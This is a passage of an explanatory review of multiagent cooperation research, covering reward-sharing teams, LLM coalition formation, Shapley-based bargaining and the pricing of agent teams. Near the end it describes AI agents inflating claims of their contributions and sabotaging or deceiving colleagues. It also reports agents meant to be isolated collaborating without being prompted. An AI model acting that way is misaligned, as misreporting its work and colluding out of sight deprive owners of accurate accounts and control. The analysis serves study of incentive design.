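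These agents do not quite fit the definition of self-interest used so far. They cooperated in the test because of habits they learned in training, where other agents' rewards sometimes counted toward their own. Those habits might disappear if an owner kept training such an agent only on its own payoff.

### Teams that share reward

In *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) assigned learners to teams and gave each member its team's average reward. In one experiment, 30 agents met at random to play single rounds of the prisoners' dilemma. Cooperating reduced an agent's reward by c and raised the other agent's by b. Each agent could see the other's team but not its identity.

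Radke and colleagues calculate when cooperation pays for an agent that meets a teammate with probability ν. With a teammate, cooperating raises the pair's total by b − c, and the agent gets half of this. With an outsider, it simply loses c. Cooperation pays on average if ν(b − c)/2 is at least (1 − ν)c, which simplifies to

ν ≥ 2c/(b + c).

With c = 1, the chance of meeting a teammate must be at least 67% if the benefit b is 2, 33% if b is 5 and 18% if b is 10. The experiment divided 30 agents into equal teams in six ways, from two teams of fifteen to fifteen pairs. The chance of meeting a teammate is below the required level in 13 of the 18 combinations of team structure and benefit.

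Even so, teams always earned more than 30 agents acting individually. When b was 2, agents in teams of six cooperated with teammates and defected against outsiders. When b was 5 or 10, they cooperated with both, and every team structure earned about as much as a single team of 30. The formula predicts defection in seven of those twelve cases.

The formula makes this look more surprising than it is, because it assumes an agent bears the full cost of helping an outsider. In the experiment, the whole team shared that cost. If the team shares both costs and gains, the condition becomes ν ≥ c/b, which fails in only four of the twelve cases. The cooperation is still partly puzzling, since the agents could see who was an outsider, and a team does best by cooperating only with its own members. Radke and colleagues suggest in later work that the steady reward from helping teammates pushes learners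 towards cooperating in general.

In a second game, Cleanup, six agents each make more than one choice. They earn a reward of 1 for each apple they pick, but apples grow only if an agent cleans a nearby river, and cleaning earns nothing.

| Teams | Usual division of labour | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Six agents on their own | Five pick, one cleans | Very low |
| One team of six | Two pick, four clean | High |
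| Two teams of three, or three of two | Four pick, two clean | Highest |

Free riding explains the first row, but not why the single team did worse than the smaller ones, because its members shared everything and gained nothing by shirking. Instead, they had trouble learning. When six agents share every apple, each gets a sixth of it no matter who picked it, so an agent's reward barely depends on whether its own work was useful. Engineers call this the credit assignment problem.

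The three pairs had a free-rider problem between teams. Two of them each supplied a cleaner, and both members of the third picked apples.

### Mixing own, team and group reward

Agents can share only part of their rewards. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, gave each agent a weighted mix of its own reward, its team's average and the whole group's average. They tested 21 mixes in Cleanup with three teams of two. The last three columns of the table, calculated from the weights, show what an agent receives when somebody picks one apple.

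| Weights: own, team, group | Average reward | Own apple | Teammate's apple | Another team's apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 230.3 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.2, 0, 0.8 | 305.5 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 299.4 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 249.8 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |

Entirely selfish agents earned the least, but a small weight on an agent's own reward raised the average reward by a third compared with full sharing. Under full sharing, four agents cleaned the river and two picked apples. The cleaners had little reason to switch, since they earned as much from others' apples as from their own. With a weight of 0.2 on their own reward, two of the cleaners switched to picking, and the other two kept the river clean enough. When the weight on their own reward rose to 0.4, with the rest on the team's, some agents that should have cleaned also tried to pick apples, and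 the average fell.

A little selfishness therefore helped agents that learn by trial and error, but it would not help agents that could work out the best plan in advance, because a group that shares all its rewards already has an incentive to follow that plan.

*Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (Radke, Larson and colleagues, 2023) found that some team structures help agents specialise, but that large teams make it harder to tell what each member contributed and do worse than smaller ones. In *Learning to Learn Group Alignment* (2023), agents adjust during training how much weight they give to their own rewards and to the group's. Agents placed in one large group can then get a clearer learning signal by giving a little weight to their own rewards.

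In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026), each agent uses a separate neural network to choose its opponent, and that network learns from the payoff of the game that follows. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) cites experiments in which learning to choose partners was enough for cooperation to emerge, because agents learned to leave partners that defected. The threat of being left resembles the threat of expulsion in Charness and Yang's experiment with people.

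### Language models that choose their teams

A language model can read a description of two teams and state which it prefers, without training in a particular game. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (April 2026) models such agents as players in a hedonic game and tests over 2,400 episodes whether they settle into stable teams.

Each episode had six agents, two each from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, and one question to answer. Every agent had a score for mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. In each round, the agents considered whether to stay in their team or move, and one agent could move. An episode ended when no agent wanted to move, or after 30 rounds.

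The researchers wrote a five-step prompt for these decisions. It asks the agent to:

1. list the skills in its current team and in the team it might join
2. look for gaps and overlaps in those skills
3. estimate how well each team would do on the task
4. estimate what coordination would cost each team
5. state a preference, based on the payoff it expects per member

They compared it with simpler ways of asking, using 400 episodes for each.

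| How the agents decided | Nash-stable outcomes | Correct answers | Same choice when asked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 41.8% | 72% | 64% |
| General step-by-step reasoning | 58.4% | 75% | 74% |
| Majority of several lines of reasoning | 62.7% | 77% | 79% |
| Five-step prompt | 73.2% | 81% | 86% |

In a Nash-stable outcome, no agent gains by moving, so the study's payoff formula can be used to check these figures. The formula takes the best score any team member has in each of the three skills, averages those scores, and subtracts a coordination cost of 0.15 × k^1.3, where k is the number of members. The members split the result equally.

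In the study's worked example, two agents would each earn about three times as much alone as in a pair, but the example compares the pair only with a trio. The first agent has scores of 0.68, 0.30 and 0.40, so alone it earns their average, 0.46, minus 0.15, which is 0.31. The second agent earns 0.30 alone. As a pair they produce 0.58 − 0.37 = 0.21, or about 0.10 each, while members of the trio get 0.02 each.

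By the formula, each of the six agents in the experiment earns between 0.51 and 0.57 alone, at most 0.19 in a pair and less in any larger team. So the only Nash-stable division is the one in which every agent works alone.

The stable outcomes cannot mostly have been agents staying alone, given the study's other figures. The agents formed 2.8 teams per episode on average, with 2.1 members each. An episode has six teams if everybody works alone and at least one otherwise, so at most 36% of the episodes can have ended with everybody alone. Therefore, in at least half of the stable outcomes, some agent could have gained by leaving its team, according to the formula.

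These outcomes counted as stable because the researchers tested stability by asking the agents about each possible move three times and taking the majority answer. In one episode from the stable group, a GPT-4 agent stopped working alone and joined a pair, reasoning that its mathematics would complement their factual knowledge. By the formula, its payoff fell from 0.57 to 0.04.

Either the agents ignored their payoffs, or the experiment used payoffs other than those in the printed formula. Either way, the 73.2% measures how often the models accepted the teams they had chosen. This fits the last column of the table, where the methods with the most consistent answers also produced the most stability.

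The rise in correct answers is more useful because it does not depend on the formula. Teams of mixed models answered 81% of the questions correctly, compared with 68% to 76% for teams from a single model family. But the models dated from early 2024, and much stronger ones may choose differently. Stability fell as the groups grew, from 82.3% with four agents to 57.2% with ten.

### Bargaining with estimated contributions

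The agents in that study could choose a team but not their pay. *Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lets language models bargain over payments, with the Shapley value (an agent's average marginal contribution) as a guide.

The simplest test is an escape room. One agent has to pull a lever, for a reward of −1, so that the other can leave through a door and receive 10. Neither agent gains anything alone, and together they gain 9, so the Shapley value gives each 4.5. The agent that leaves must therefore transfer 5.5 to the other.

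Before acting, each agent makes a rough estimate of what the group could earn if everybody cooperated. It then asks the others for payment if its planned action would help them, or offers them compensation if it would harm them. The agents state their plans and proposed payments in a fixed format, and reply to each other by accepting, rejecting or making a counter-offer.

The agents bargain again after the task. Each one reviews the record of the task, calculates the group's total reward, and estimates how much lower that total would have been without its own work. It bases its claim on this estimate. The agents argue over the claims until they agree on a division, then transfer the rewards.

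In the escape room, agents without negotiation always failed, and ordinary negotiation sometimes worked. Agents that used only the first stage cooperated, but whoever secured an agreement first tended to get too much. Agents that used both stages cooperated and ended up with close to 4.5 each.

In a longer game, four heroes fought a monster. A hero earned 2 points for attacking but only 0.5 for healing a team-mate or drawing the monster's attacks, although the team could not win without this support. The team also shared a reward for winning quickly with few deaths. The reported damage suggests that teams that only negotiated never did enough to kill the monster in nine trials at three levels of difficulty. Teams that used the full procedure did enough in eight of the nine, largely because more of them took turns drawing the attacks.

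The evidence that the rewards were fair is weaker. Hua and colleagues compare each hero's share with a benchmark based on what the hero did. Shares from the full procedure differed from the benchmark by 1.0 percentage point on average, and shares from the first stage alone differed by 2.4. But every benchmark share lay between 22% and 30%, so an equal split would have differed by only 2.0 percentage points.

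The last test used a simulated software company in which six agents played different roles. The researchers measured output by counting lines of code, approved decisions, documents and bug fixes, with a range of weights for each. When the company wrote a body mass index calculator, the shares were as follows.

| Role | Share of the reward | Share by measured output |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 25% | 31–47% |
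| Chief technology officer | 25% | 5–12% |
| Chief product officer | 20% | 5–14% |
| Chief executive | 15% | 8–18% |
| Code reviewer | 12% | 11–18% |
| Counsellor | 3% | 2–6% |

The programmer wrote 45 of the 52 lines of code and made half of the bug fixes, but got the same reward as the technology officer, who made two decisions. Hua and colleagues attribute such gaps to judgements about management that counting cannot capture. That may be partly right, since a good early decision can be worth more than many lines of code, but the experiment does not show that these two decisions were worth that much.

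### Paying for agents and messages

Agents bargain over shares once a team exists. Eslami (2026), in *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems*, proposes deciding beforehand which agents and lines of communication to include. The coordinator of a task should activate an agent only if the value it is likely to add exceeds the cost of running it. Two agents should be able to exchange messages only if the benefit outweighs the extra text, the delay and the risk of passing on mistakes.

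The proposed method adds one agent at a time. It picks the agent that would add the most value, activates it if that value exceeds its cost, and stops when no remaining agent is worth activating. Eslami tested it on 500 artificial tasks with eight candidate agents. It achieved 99.5% of the best possible result while using about two agents per task, compared with 38.8% when all eight were activated and 67.1% when agents were selected at random.

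The simulation favours small teams, because agents with the same skill add little and each extra pair of agents incurs a penalty. When Eslami gave certain pairs a bonus for working together, the method's result fell as low as 66% of the best, because the method considers agents one by one and misses this kind of synergy. In the running example, if running each agent subtracts 15 from the total, the first agent produces only 10, so the method stops before activating anyone. All four together would produce 76, a gain of 16 after subtracting 60 for running them.

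When Eslami added random errors to the estimates, about as large as the contributions themselves, the method reached only 79% of the best result. The simulation did not test the prices for communication, and it used no real language models.

### When agents gain by inflating their contributions

An agent paid according to its estimated contribution has a reason to inflate that estimate, whereas random errors can go either way. Eslami lists other temptations, such as exaggerating confidence to be selected, sending needless messages to look useful, and withholding information.

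When the agents in the software company developed a painting program, their final shares of the reward depended partly on who gave way. The programmer asked for 40%, arguing, "Without me, no app exists." The chief executive asked for 20% because the project could not have begun without its approval, but it backed down and got 5%. The product officer asked for 25%, rejected lower valuations of its documents and got 20%, although its measured output was worth between 6% and 16%.

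The calculation in Shapley-Coop leaves room for such arguments. Its formula for the final claim uses the weights of the Shapley value but applies them all to the agent's contribution to the full team. Because the weights add up to 1, the claim equals that contribution. In the escape room, nothing happens without both agents, so each can claim the whole 9. In the convex variant of the running example, where the full team produces 100 and a trio 60, each of the four agents can claim 40. Their claims add up to 160, so bargaining has to remove the excess 60.

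Eslami suggests aiming for the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, a payment rule under which, in ideal conditions, no agent gains by misreporting. It pays each agent the value that the agent adds for everyone, which is again 40 in the convex variant. The agents would get 160 in total from a team that produces 100, so someone would have to contribute the other 60. Eslami does not claim that agents would still gain nothing by misreporting if the rule relied on estimated contributions.

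A better safeguard is to measure contributions without asking the agents. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes repeating the work with some agents removed. A computer replays the record up to the first turn of a removed agent. The remaining agents then continue afresh, with a fixed substitute, which may do nothing, in place of each removed agent. An evaluator scores each result, and these scores are the coalition values v(S) used to calculate the Shapley value. The proposal is a theoretical framework without experiments.

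The method deals with boasting, but a full calculation for six agents means doing the job up to 62 more times, because they form 63 coalitions. The results also depend on the substitute. A programmer looks indispensable if the substitute does nothing, but much less so if it is another good model.

Sabotaging a colleague can benefit an agent, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does not because it reduces the total to be shared. In the earlier example of a reviewer and two coders, each coder has a Shapley value of 10. If one coder secretly disables the other, the task is still worth 60, but the remaining coder is now indispensable and gets 30. Agents can also gain by using false names or hiding skills, and replaying the work would not reveal either.

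### Agents that work for different owners

In the experiments with language models, self-interest is mostly a role set by the prompt, which gives an agent a payoff to pursue. Neither the agent nor its owner loses anything if the agent earns less. Developers have also trained these models to be helpful, and the agents in a game often run on the same model. Both may make agreement easier than it would be between strangers. The coalition study assumes that agents report their preferences truthfully.

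Unlike prompted agents, reinforcement learners have their behaviour shaped by rewards. Those that learned only from their own payoffs failed to form pairs, defected in the prisoners' dilemma and left the river dirty. If a company trained its agent on the money it earned, the agent might behave more like these learners than like a polite negotiator. High rates of cooperation among prompted agents are therefore weak evidence about agents that work for competing firms. The inflated claims in the software company are somewhat stronger evidence, since real stakes would give agents more reason to exaggerate.

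Owners also cannot assume that the prompt determines whom an agent will work with. The evaluation organisation METR (August 2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that in July 2026, agents that were meant to be isolated from one another worked together without being prompted to.

A more informative experiment would use agents from several companies, give each agent a real budget, private instructions and the option of working alone, and let agents meet the same partners again. It would compare what they earned with what they could have earned in other teams, instead of asking whether they were satisfied.

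Unlike the agents in these games, companies can sign contracts with each other. They could agree on a price for each part of a job before the work starts, so there would be no shares to argue about afterwards. This would work well for software that has to pass a set of tests, but less well for research or advice, where quality is harder to check.
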